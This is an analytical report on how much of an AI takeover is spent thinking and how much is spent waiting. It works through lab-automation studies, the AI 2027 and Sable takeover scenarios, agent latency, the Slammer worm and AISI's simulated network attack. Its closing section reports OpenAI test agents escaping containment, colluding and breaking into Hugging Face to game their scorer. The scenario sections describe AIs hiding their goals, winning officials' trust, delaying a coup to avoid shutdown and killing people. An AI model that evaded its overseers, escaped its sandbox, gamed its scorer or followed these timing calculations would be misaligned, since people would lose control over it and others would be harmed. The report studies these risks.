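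After that stage, rentosertib had to go through the same kinds of trials as any other drug. A safety trial enrolled 78 healthy people. In a small trial in China, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for up to 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity. These results are encouraging, but the drug is still well short of approval, so they don't provide a full timeline. AI may have improved the trials' odds of success, but designing the drug faster didn't shorten the 12 weeks of treatment, just as Moderna's trial still had to wait for infections.

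### Counting rounds in automated laboratories

Automated laboratories provide more direct evidence, because researchers can count the rounds of experiments. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot try to match a target's light absorption by mixing red, yellow and blue dyes with water. In half the runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose each mixture after seeing the earlier results. In the other half, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test.

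| Target | Rounds with Bayesian optimisation | Rounds with Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 |

Opus 5 saved time by needing fewer rounds rather than by choosing faster. It took an average of 19 seconds to choose a mixture, slightly longer than the 16 seconds for Bayesian optimisation, and the robot then worked for about 4.5 minutes. Choosing instantly would have shortened each round by less than 7%. On target 1, needing fewer rounds cut the total time from about 100 minutes to 48. Qin and colleagues did not tell Opus 5 that it was mixing dyes, so the saving came from using the results better rather than from remembering facts about colour.

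The experiment was small, with one run per method for each target, and the task was simple. Bayesian optimisation started with 12 random mixtures, while Opus 5 started with five that it chose itself. Neither set depended on earlier results, so each could count as a single round. That would shrink the gap on target 2 from 11 rounds (34 for Bayesian optimisation and 23 for Opus 5) to four (23 and 19). Bayesian optimisation also had the closer match on that target after all 48 rounds. The experiment compared Opus 5 with another algorithm, so it doesn't show how many rounds a human scientist would have needed.

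Running tests in parallel also reduces the number of rounds, but it can worsen the result or require more tests in total. *tidyHEBO* (Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets, 2026) compared batches of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 tests with running one test at a time on a standard set of optimisation problems. Larger batches generally needed fewer rounds, but a score for how far the search stayed from the best possible result worsened by 9%, 10%, 25% and 34% respectively. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a search for proteins, where batches of up to 16 took fewer rounds but more tests in total. Part of the reason, as *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains, is that a planner who fills a batch with the most promising options can end up with near copies of the same test. The planner can choose more varied tests, but still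 has to choose the whole batch before seeing any of its results.

In January 2026, the researchers behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, corrected their claims about how new its materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can run, but doesn't treat its count of new materials as reliable. It also describes a study of AI systems operating a microscope, in which systems that did well on questions about the subject were not reliably skilled in the laboratory.

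In a much larger project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports six rounds in six months, covering about 36,000 recipes. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record. But the project did not compare GPT-5 with another planner, so it did not test whether AI reduces the number of rounds. People also improved the materials and gave GPT-5 the paper describing the previous record before the fourth round. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* argues that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", meaning repeated rounds of testing.

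The timing suggests that much of the wait had little to do with biology. The reactions usually needed 20 hours, so six rounds account for about five days of the six months. The rest went on tasks such as preparing thousands of recipes, finding ingredients and fixing equipment problems. Smith and colleagues completed the last three rounds in two months, so they were already getting faster. A better-organised laboratory could probably have cut the time a great deal without reducing the number of rounds. Six months is therefore a poor guide to the minimum for this project, and the minimum would be below five days for a planner who needed fewer than six rounds.

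## Three takeover scenarios with dates

More recent takeover stories give dates or intervals for most stages, unlike Yudkowsky's one-week plan. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, has a "race" ending in which AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable, which takes about three years to become unstoppable. They also outlined a much shorter version but decided not to write it.

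These stories are meant to be plausible. Their dates show what their writers think a takeover would have to wait for, but don't measure how long it would wait.

### The race ending of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors wrote their scenario after running about 25 tabletop exercises and getting feedback from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027, the company has Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person and secretly has different goals from the company's. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

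| Date | Step | What it waits for | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September to November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5, a successor loyal to itself | Thinking, and computers for experiments | Mostly cognitive |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to continue | People | Wall-clock |
| November 2027 to mid-2028 | Agent-5 gains the trust of officials and then the public | People | Wall-clock |
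| 2028 to early 2030 | Factories build robots and more factories | Physical work | Wall-clock |
| 2028 to 2029 | Agent-5 and a Chinese AI agree on a joint successor, which replaces both | People, and work on the chips | Wall-clock |
| Early to mid-2030 | Factories expand for three more months, and then the AI attacks | Physical work and the AI's own choice | Wall-clock |

The period from the start of September 2027 to the middle of 2030 lasts 34 months. The story's AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task in December 2027, so about 31 of those months (91%) come after that.

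The critical path runs through the design of Agent-5, the months spent gaining trust and the robot build-up. The deal with the Chinese AI probably has slack, because the factories keep growing while the two sides negotiate. If thinking took no time, the plan would finish at most three months sooner, in about March 2030. The real saving would be smaller, since Agent-4 also needs computers for its experiments and the committee needs time to vote.

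"AI 2027" supposes that Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it experiences a century in the six months before mid-2028. It still needs those six months because officials and the public learn to trust it at human speed. "AI 2027" says that gaining this trust would be plausible even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That makes the step easier to believe, but the scenario doesn't explain why it should take six months rather than two or 20.

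The committee's vote takes up little of the timeline, but the rest of the story depends on it. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of 6–4 to continue, and people stay in control. A critical-path diagram can include the weeks a decision takes, but it leaves out the possibility that the answer is no.

### When the takeover is complete

The 34 months end with an attack, but people lose control long before then. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The takeover takes about four months if measured to that point instead of to the attack.

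Faster thinking could save a much larger share of that shorter period. Agent-4's research takes up to three of the four months before people lose their last chance, so instant thinking might remove most of that time, even though it would save less than a tenth of the time before the attack.

OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, and its algorithms already improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI. Putting 50 into the inverted form of Amdahl's law as both the speed factor and the overall speedup gives a p of exactly 1, which leaves no time for waiting. Yet in the scenario, a shortage of computers for experiments is holding OpenBrain back. For March 2027, when an earlier system writes code 30 times as fast as people and progress is four times as fast, the same calculation gives a more ordinary p of 0.78.

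These figures could be consistent if better researchers can make the same progress with fewer or smaller experiments. OpenBrain also avoids a long wait by updating its existing model almost continuously instead of starting giant new training runs. If that stopped working and Agent-5 needed a three-month training run after the research was done, this stage of the scenario could take twice as long.

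Agent-5 spends some of the time after December 2027 waiting by choice. It could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but people would probably still be able to switch it off. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, it cares much more about reliability than speed. If it waited a few years to colonise space, it would lose a tiny part of what it could eventually reach, while a failed coup could stop it permanently. The 34 months therefore include a safety margin, and an AI that was less patient or more afraid of being replaced might act sooner.

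The rest of the wait is harder to avoid. In the summary on the *AI 2027* website, the AI attacks once people have built enough robots. If it killed everyone before then, nobody would be left to maintain the power stations and computers it runs on.

### Robot production and wartime factories

The robot build-up is the longest stage, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give more support for its pace than for that of any other stage after superintelligence. They compare it to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, but in their scenario the conversion goes about five times as fast. They call this speed "a reasonable guess" for a million superintelligences after allowing for bottlenecks, and say they are very uncertain about it.

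A fivefold speedup with s at 200 implies a p of about 0.80. If speed were the AI's only advantage, thinking would have had to take up four-fifths of the critical path of wartime conversion. That seems too high, since factories had to make new tools and put up buildings. But the AI in the story also designs robots that are cheaper to make, gives workers detailed instructions through their phones and glasses, and operates in special zones where governments have waived most regulations. These advantages could remove steps and make a fivefold speedup more plausible than p alone suggests.

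The guess has a large effect on the date. A build-up that takes 20 months at five times the wartime pace would take 50 months at twice the wartime pace, which would move the attack from mid-2030 to the end of 2032. At ten times the wartime pace it would take ten months, but the attack might not come ten months earlier, because the deal with the Chinese AI could then become the longest chain.

The authors also estimate how quickly the new economy could grow, noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Their comparison with the Empire State Building implies that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs about 600,000 tons. The factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so on those figures it would produce its own weight in about five months.

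That is a helpful check on the scale, but a car factory doesn't make most of what goes into a car. Its steel, batteries and chips come from other plants, and the calculation leaves out their weight. Hanson raised the same problem about self-sufficient nanotechnology. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly deal with it by having the young robot economy buy from the human one and take over its equipment. The supply chains therefore already exist, but each supplier still has its own delivery times.

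It is also unclear how many robots would be enough. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million a month. The scenario's overall growth figure, about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than an economy that doubles every 20 years, implies a doubling every 7.6 months. If robot production doubled every 7.6 to 12 months, there would be around 50 million robots by mid-2030. The world has more than three billion human workers, so each robot would have to replace at least 60 of them to keep today's economy running. An AI that no longer cared about feeding people could manage with a much smaller economy, and the robots might be far more productive than workers. If neither is true, the takeover would have to wait longer or growth would have to be faster.

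### Criticism and later comments on pace

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects to the final attack. It argues that if medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, and progress was still accelerating, it would be implausible for people to still lack wearable devices that protected them from new infections by mid-2030. Better manufacturing would also let them make far more of what they needed locally. The response acknowledges that this doesn't answer every kind of attack in the scenario.

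Waiting may be less safe for the AI than Agent-5 assumes, because 31 months of rapid progress would also improve people's defences. But in the race ending, the AI runs most of the research and has already captured governments and the media. People would benefit from the extra months only if they had defences that the AI hadn't designed and couldn't disable.

In July 2025 the *AI 2027* authors pushed back by a year and a half their median date for an AI that can do the work of the best human coders. In November they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. These changes would delay the whole scenario without changing the time between superintelligence and takeover.

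In AI 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years.

### Sable's three years

In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on difficult mathematics problems. Most of the intervals below come from SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

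| Interval | Step | What it waits for | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | Sable works on the problems and makes a plan | Thinking | Cognitive |
| Days | Galvanic trains it further and releases it to businesses | People | Wall-clock |
| Not stated | Sable gets computers of its own, and a smaller version reaches the public | People and hardware | Mostly wall-clock |
| 2 months | It gathers money, helpers, and access to robots and laboratories | People | Wall-clock |
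| 3 months | It goes on gathering them, until rival AIs become its main concern | People | Wall-clock |
| About 2½ years | It causes a pandemic, and robots begin replacing workers who have died | Disease and factories | Wall-clock |
| At 3 years | It understands its own mind well enough to redesign itself | Not clear | Not clear |
| About a week | Now superintelligent, it develops molecular machinery | Experiments | Wall-clock |

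The stated intervals before the final week add up to 35 months, which fits the three years if the stages without a stated duration together took about a month.

Whether Sable is superhuman during those years depends on the standard. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, on its first night, but it chooses not to because that would attract attention. By that standard, it is superhuman for almost the whole story. But it becomes superintelligent only at the end, after its breakthrough in understanding itself. In AI 2027, superintelligence comes before the long wait for robots.

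AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document about a video version of the story, quotes a passage from the book that equates Sable's first night with 14,000 years of human thought. Nearly all of this comes from 200,000 chips working in parallel, so a single chain of reasoning would gain much less than the figure suggests. Each chip produces 100 units of thought a second. If each unit is worth one word, a chip would think 30 times as fast as a person thinking at 200 words a minute, and would do about a month of human thinking in a night. At that speed, each stream would be roughly three times as fast as the leading models of October 2026.

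After leaving Galvanic, Sable's central copy runs on 2,000 chips, 1% of the number it had on the first night. Repeating that night's thinking would take it 67 days, although copies running for customers could help. Some of the three years may therefore be due to a shortage of computers, which faster thinking alone would not fix.

Sable causes the pandemic because it fears rival AIs but still needs people to run its infrastructure. Many survivors need its help to find treatments, and robots begin to replace the dead about a year and a half after the outbreak. By the end of the third year, a shrinking human population is still working alongside the robots. Sable has its breakthrough before the replacement is finished, and after that it regards ordinary robots as primitive.

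The critical path to the ending therefore runs through Sable's understanding of itself, though the pandemic and the robots take up more of the story. They keep rivals away and the computers running while Sable works on the problem. If Sable had made the breakthrough in the first year, it wouldn't have needed robots to replace people.

Agent-4 also has to understand its own mind before it can build a successor that shares its goals. This takes Agent-4 two or three months and Sable more than ten times as long. Both durations could be right, because Agent-4 has far more computing power and works inside the company that owns it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they estimated their research milestones by forecasting how long people would need without AI and adjusting for the expected speedup. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the timing of their story as illustrative.

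A retelling can easily drop a step, as AI in Context's video does. In the book, Sable relies on Galvanic's engineers to train it the next morning, which strengthens the patterns of thought it wants later copies to have. In the video, it retrains itself and doesn't have to wait for the engineers.

### The shorter story

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website that they aimed for "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. If this had worked, the story could have jumped from the first night to the final chapter, in which a superintelligence develops molecular machinery in about a week. They chose the slower route partly because readers would have found a very fast one less believable.

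The three years are therefore not Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the minimum. But the final week of experiments can't just move to the beginning, because by that point in the published story Sable has had years to gain access to laboratories and control over robots. On its first night, it is inside Galvanic's data centre without direct internet access, and it would still have to get out and find a laboratory before it could begin the experiments. The laboratory order in the 2008 plan is a guide to how long one delivery might take, but not to the time needed for everything else.

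The shorter story also relies on very fast replication. According to SuperSummary, Sable's molecular factories may double as often as once an hour. Starting from one kilogram, they could reach a million tonnes in 30 hours if they had enough materials and energy. The robot economy in AI 2027 needs more than seven months for one doubling, so this difference alone could turn years of building into a few days. (Sable eventually runs into a physical limit of its own, because its growing number of fusion reactors produce more heat than the Earth can easily get rid of.)

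The hourly figure has much weaker support than the one for robots. As with the one-week plan, we can't infer from fast molecular movements how many designs would fail before one could copy itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagine artificial organisms that double twice a day, but only as something the robot economy might eventually produce, and the takeover in their scenario doesn't depend on them.

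Yudkowsky and Soares defend sudden leaps by pointing to 6 August 1945, when the world learned from the news that an atomic bomb had fallen on Japan. The bomb surprised outsiders, but the Manhattan Project had been working on it for years, so the example fits a secret takeover that takes years better than one that takes a week.

### The calendars with instant thinking

The durations can now be recalculated as if every cognitive step took no time.

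| Story and endpoint | As written | With instant thinking | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027, until people lose their last chance | About 4 months | At least 1 month | Trust and experiments |
| AI 2027, until the attack | About 34 months | At least 31 months | Trust, robots and caution |
| Sable, if understanding itself takes only thought | 3 years and a week | About 10 weeks | Release, laboratory access and experiments |
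| Sable, if it also has to wait for experiments or computers | 3 years and a week | Up to 3 years and a week | The same steps, plus that wait |
| Sable's shorter story | Not stated | At least a week | Escape, laboratory access and experiments |

The ten weeks consist of a few days for Sable's release, two months for it to find a laboratory and a week for the experiments. The two months is based on the less capable version of Sable. A superintelligent Sable might well find a laboratory faster, so ten weeks isn't a firm minimum.

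Of the three timelines, Sable's depends most on how an analyst classifies a single step, in which Sable comes to understand its own mind. Instant thinking would save more than nine-tenths of the story's time if that step is purely cognitive, but may save almost none if it mostly needs experiments or more computers. The story contains little evidence either way, and research on today's models doesn't establish how many experiments such a breakthrough would need.

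Waiting is also riskier for Sable than for Agent-5. Agent-5 can come to terms with its only serious rival, so it can spend years making its position safer. Sable fears that another AI will overtake it, and it acts after about five months, while it still depends on people. The physical steps might take the same time in either situation, but an AI with dangerous competitors would have a reason to accept a quicker plan that was more likely to fail.

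Human decisions could change these durations too. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could require laboratories to check orders for dangerous genetic material and could make the internet much harder to attack. Such measures would block some routes and add waiting time to others. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that extra time helps only if people use it to change course.

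People could also do much of the slow work for the AI. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe another possible future, in which companies gradually give AIs more of the economy to run, until one day the AIs could win if they worked together. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, expects something similar. In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that investors will compete to build thousands of automated factories. The factories and robots would still take years to build, but those years would pass before any AI had a plan. The critical path would be very short if measured from the AI's first hostile act, because people would already have finished the slowest steps.

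## Waiting time inside purely digital operations

Factories, laboratories and human trust account for most of the time in those stories. A plan that runs entirely on computers needs no factories or laboratories, but it still includes wall-clock steps. A program takes time to run however quickly an AI decides to run it, and data takes time to cross a network. Most of these steps are far shorter than the wait for a robot factory, but a digital plan can contain thousands of them, and some depend on people.

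### Kinds of digital delay

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, a tool such as a search engine carries it out, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. The wait is usually short. *SPORK* (2026) timed agents on web research and other tasks. The median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. If 95 of 100 calls took the median time and the other five took exactly 70 seconds, those five would account for three-quarters of the waiting.

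Some programs run much longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten kinds of agent. Coding tasks often took more than ten minutes, and automated research tasks could take several hours, about 90% of which was spent running experiments.

Training a model can take minutes, or three months or more for the largest models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each task, and one task required further training of a small model that reads DNA.

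Moving ten terabytes (80 trillion bits) of data over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A faster thinker can't speed up the transfer, but it might work out that only a tenth of the data matters, which would cut the wait to 2.2 hours.

Waiting times vary because each operator sets its own schedules and rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time. At 60 requests a minute, for example, 10,000 requests take 2 hours and 47 minutes. If a job runs once a night, anything that needs it waits up to 24 hours, and 12 on average.

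People can be even slower. Chang and colleagues also examined 178,799 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps. Users spent some of that time deciding what to ask for next, so the idle time is only a rough guide to how long an approval takes.

| Wait | Example | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | Web research | About 1 second, sometimes over a minute |
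| Long program | Research experiments | Up to several hours |
| Model training | Small model to largest models | Minutes to months |
| Data transfer | 10 terabytes at 1 gigabit a second | 22 hours |
| Rate limit | 10,000 requests at 60 a minute | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Scheduled job | Once a night | Up to 24 hours |
| Human reply | Gap between steps of a session | Minutes to hours |

More money or better access could shorten many of these waits. A connection ten times as fast, for example, carries the same data in a tenth of the time, though an AI has to obtain that connection, or the extra chips, first. Most physical waits are harder to shorten, because no amount of money can speed up a process like the growth of a cell culture that much.

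### A loop of 100 turns

Suppose an agent needs 100 turns to finish a job, and in each turn the model writes for 20 seconds and then waits 30 seconds for a tool. The job takes 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. If the model runs ten times as fast, it writes for only two seconds per turn, and the job takes 3,200 seconds. Even an infinitely fast model would need 3,000 seconds.

| Change | Total time (seconds) |
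| --- | --- |
| None | 5,000 |
| Tools twice as fast | 3,500 |
| Model ten times as fast | 3,200 |
| Model infinitely fast | 3,000 |
| 60 turns instead of 100 | 3,000 |
| Model ten times as fast, and 60 turns | 1,920 |

Doing the job in 60 turns saves as much time as thinking infinitely fast, because cutting a turn also cuts the wait that comes with it. The same is true of rounds of experiments in a laboratory.

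Waiting for one human reply can add more delay than all 100 tool calls. If the job also needs somebody's approval, and that takes an hour, the minimum time rises from 3,000 seconds to 6,600.

### Where agents spend their time

The 20 and 30 seconds in that example are invented, and measured figures vary widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the run time across several benchmarks. But Chang and colleagues found that tools and other software took most of the time, or about as much as the model, in five of their ten applications.

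Part of the difference comes from the work itself, since an agent that trains models or runs large tests has more to wait for than one that mostly reasons about text. But agents doing the same kind of work can also divide their time in opposite ways. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed an agent operating a desktop computer and found that planning and reflection took 76% to 96% of the time. When Chang and colleagues timed a different agent on desktop tasks, the simulated desktop took more than 70% of the time. The two agents used different models and supporting software, so these shares describe each system as a whole rather than the task alone.

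*AgentCgroup* (2026), which covered 144 coding tasks, found that starting the agent and its isolated environment took 31% to 48% of the total time. An agent that kept its environment running could avoid repeating this start-up for every task. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that the software that passes messages between model and tools took up to 9% of the time.

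Applying Amdahl's law to each study gives the most that a faster model alone could speed up the work.

| Study | Kind of work | Model's share of time | Maximum further speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Several benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.4 to 50 |
| *OSWorld-Human* | Operating a desktop | 76–96% | 4.2 to 25 |
| *SPORK* | Database queries and web research | At most 63–84% | 2.7 to 6.3 |
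| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | Several benchmarks, including terminal tasks | At most 52–87% | 2.1 to 7.7 |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Science with specialist models | 27–46% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | Automated research | At most about 10% | 1.1 |

(Some of the waits are the experimenters' own choice. The database queries in *SPORK*, for example, had a simulated delay of at least two seconds.)

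The model's share in these studies differs from p, because p is a share of the time that people would take. Suppose that in the 100-turn job a person would need 400 seconds to think in each turn, 20 times as long as the model, and would wait the same 30 seconds for the tool. The job would take the person 43,000 seconds, or about 12 hours, and p would be 0.93. The agent already finishes 8.6 times as fast as the person, and the ceiling is 14.3. A system can therefore have a low figure in the last column and still be much faster than people. The low figure means that the system has already gained most of the speedup that faster thinking can offer on that job.

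As models get faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the time a job takes. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) ran the same agent on two machines, one with a better graphics chip. The model's share of the time was about 88% on the slower machine and 77% on the faster one. If everything else took equally long on both machines, the better chip made the model 2.2 times as fast but the whole job only 1.9 times as fast.

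Similarly, the smallest of the three Qwen models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested produced tokens about 80% faster than the largest (127 a second against 70) but took only 18% more steps a minute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote slightly faster than the largest Qwen model but took far fewer steps a minute because it spent more of its time running code. Yet on the three tasks where a specialist model helped, Sonnet finished in an average of 244 seconds against the large Qwen model's 342, since it needed about 14 steps instead of 25. Its scores were slightly lower, so it may have saved some of that time by doing less.

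Engineers can also remove a digital wait once it becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI says it raised its output speed from about 65 tokens a second to more than 1,000 with a new coding model on special hardware. The overhead of sending each request to its servers then became a bottleneck, so OpenAI changed how agents connect to them. InfoQ (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the change cut delays by up to 40% in early use. A 40% cut would let a job finish 1.67 times as fast, the same gain that an infinitely fast model would bring to the 100-turn job.

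Software can also avoid some of the wait for search results by reusing earlier answers. Chang and colleagues found that in one commercial search application, 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once and accounted for 67% of all searches. Storing the answers cut total search time by 19% in their test. This helps only when somebody has already asked the same question, which is less likely for the unusual steps in a plan.

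### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, shows how fast a digital operation can be when it hardly waits. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines.

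Slammer made no decisions after its release and didn't need a reply from one machine before trying the next. An earlier worm, Code Red, did wait for replies, and the number of machines it had infected took about 37 minutes to double, some 260 times as long as Slammer's. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same team, attributes the difference to Code Red spending most of its time waiting for replies, while Slammer could spread as fast as the network could carry it.

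Even so, Slammer ran into a physical limit. Sixteen doublings, at 8.5 seconds each, would turn one infected machine into about 65,000 in a little over two minutes. After about three minutes, the worm was producing so much traffic that parts of the network could carry no more, and its growth slowed. Copies of a cleverer worm would still have had to share the same connections.

Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but by then the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. The exposed interval, the time between a plan's first detectable act and the point after which people can no longer stop it, was therefore at most about ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast would have to be automatic.

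The ten minutes don't include the time spent preparing the worm. A security researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft issued a fix before the flaw became public, so the owners of those 75,000 machines had about six months to install it. Nobody knows how much of that time the worm's author spent working on the worm. A faster thinker could perhaps have had it ready within days of the announcement, when fewer people had installed the fix, but would have saved no time once the worm was spreading.

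An AI could use the same approach, doing all its thinking beforehand and then acting without pausing to check the results, but it couldn't correct errors during the operation. Two programming mistakes kept individual copies of Slammer from reaching parts of the internet, and the worm had no mechanism for detecting the problem. Its task was also simple, because it only had to spread. Controlling 75,000 machines and using them for a larger purpose would require decisions that depend on what those machines contain, and the AI would have to wait for that information before each decision.

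### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a task closer to that kind of operation. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Many of the steps depend on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

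Neither AISI report gives the duration of the attempts. Both give a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI says elsewhere that no model finished with fewer than 30 million. Writing 30 million tokens one after another at 80 a second would take more than four days, much longer than the human expert took. The real time was probably far shorter, because most of the tokens an agent uses are normally earlier text that it rereads at every turn, and a model reads much faster than it writes. We can't convert the token limit into hours without knowing what share of the tokens was reread text.

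Digital Today reported an elapsed time for a different AISI test, in which GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program behaved. AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on the same task, which makes the model about 69 times as fast. The inverted form of Amdahl's law then gives a p of at least 98.6%, so if the model worked in roughly the way an expert would, almost none of the expert's 12 hours could have been unavoidable waiting.

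This is good evidence that some digital tasks are nearly all thinking. At the same ratio, the 32-step attack would take 17 minutes, but there is little reason to expect the ratio to hold. An attack on a network needs a response from some machine at almost every step, while studying one program needs few outside responses. AISI's 12-hour figure is also an estimate, and AISI warns that human baselines for its longest tasks are uncertain.

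The simulation leaves out delays that a real network could add. It has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, an attacker trying to stay unnoticed might have to work more slowly or wait for somebody else to act, though a badly defended network might add very little delay. Times from real intrusions by AI agents are better evidence of how long these delays last.

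### Many copies and a single chain

An AI can raise its total output by running many copies, so that some work while others wait. In the 100-turn job, the model is idle 60% of the time and could use those gaps for other jobs. With 100 copies on separate chips, 100 such jobs would finish in the same 83 minutes, an average of one every 50 seconds. But each job would still take at least 83 minutes, because each turn needs the result of the last.

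*Exstill* (2026) points out that copies of an AI that share a chip can make each job slower. An AI with a limited supply of chips might therefore do better to run only a few copies on the critical path.

Copies could shorten the job if some of its steps didn't depend on each other. *SPORK* reports that in two sets of tasks, only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run at the same time as the previous call. If 20 of the 100 calls could overlap, there would be 80 waits instead of 100, and even a thousand copies would cut the minimum only from 3,000 seconds to 2,400.

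The AI could also guess results before they arrive. While one copy waits for a result, others could prepare for each likely answer, so that the next instruction is ready when the result arrives. The model then does its thinking during the wait, but the wait itself is no shorter. To save more time, the AI would have to start the next step before it knew the result of the last. If it guessed right half the time, the minimum for the 100-turn job would fall to about 1,500 seconds. Guessing works well for harmless steps such as looking something up, but much less well when a wrong guess breaks something or attracts attention.

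Like parallel trials in a laboratory, copies help more when attempts often fail. If each attempt at AISI's simulation had an independent 30% chance of success, running ten at once would give a 97% chance that at least one succeeded, in about the time of a single attempt. AISI could give each attempt a fresh network, but ten attempts on one real network would all face the same defenders, and the first to fail might alert them to the others.

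## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the time humans take to respond

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies have published timelines, often precise to the minute, that show how quickly the agents got through a real network and how long people took to notice and stop them.

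The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure what they could do, OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI later let investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

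### The sequence of events

Most of the times below (all in UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to a server in OpenAI's research network |
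| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI discovers the takeover of the server and disconnects it |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands at Hugging Face |
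| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
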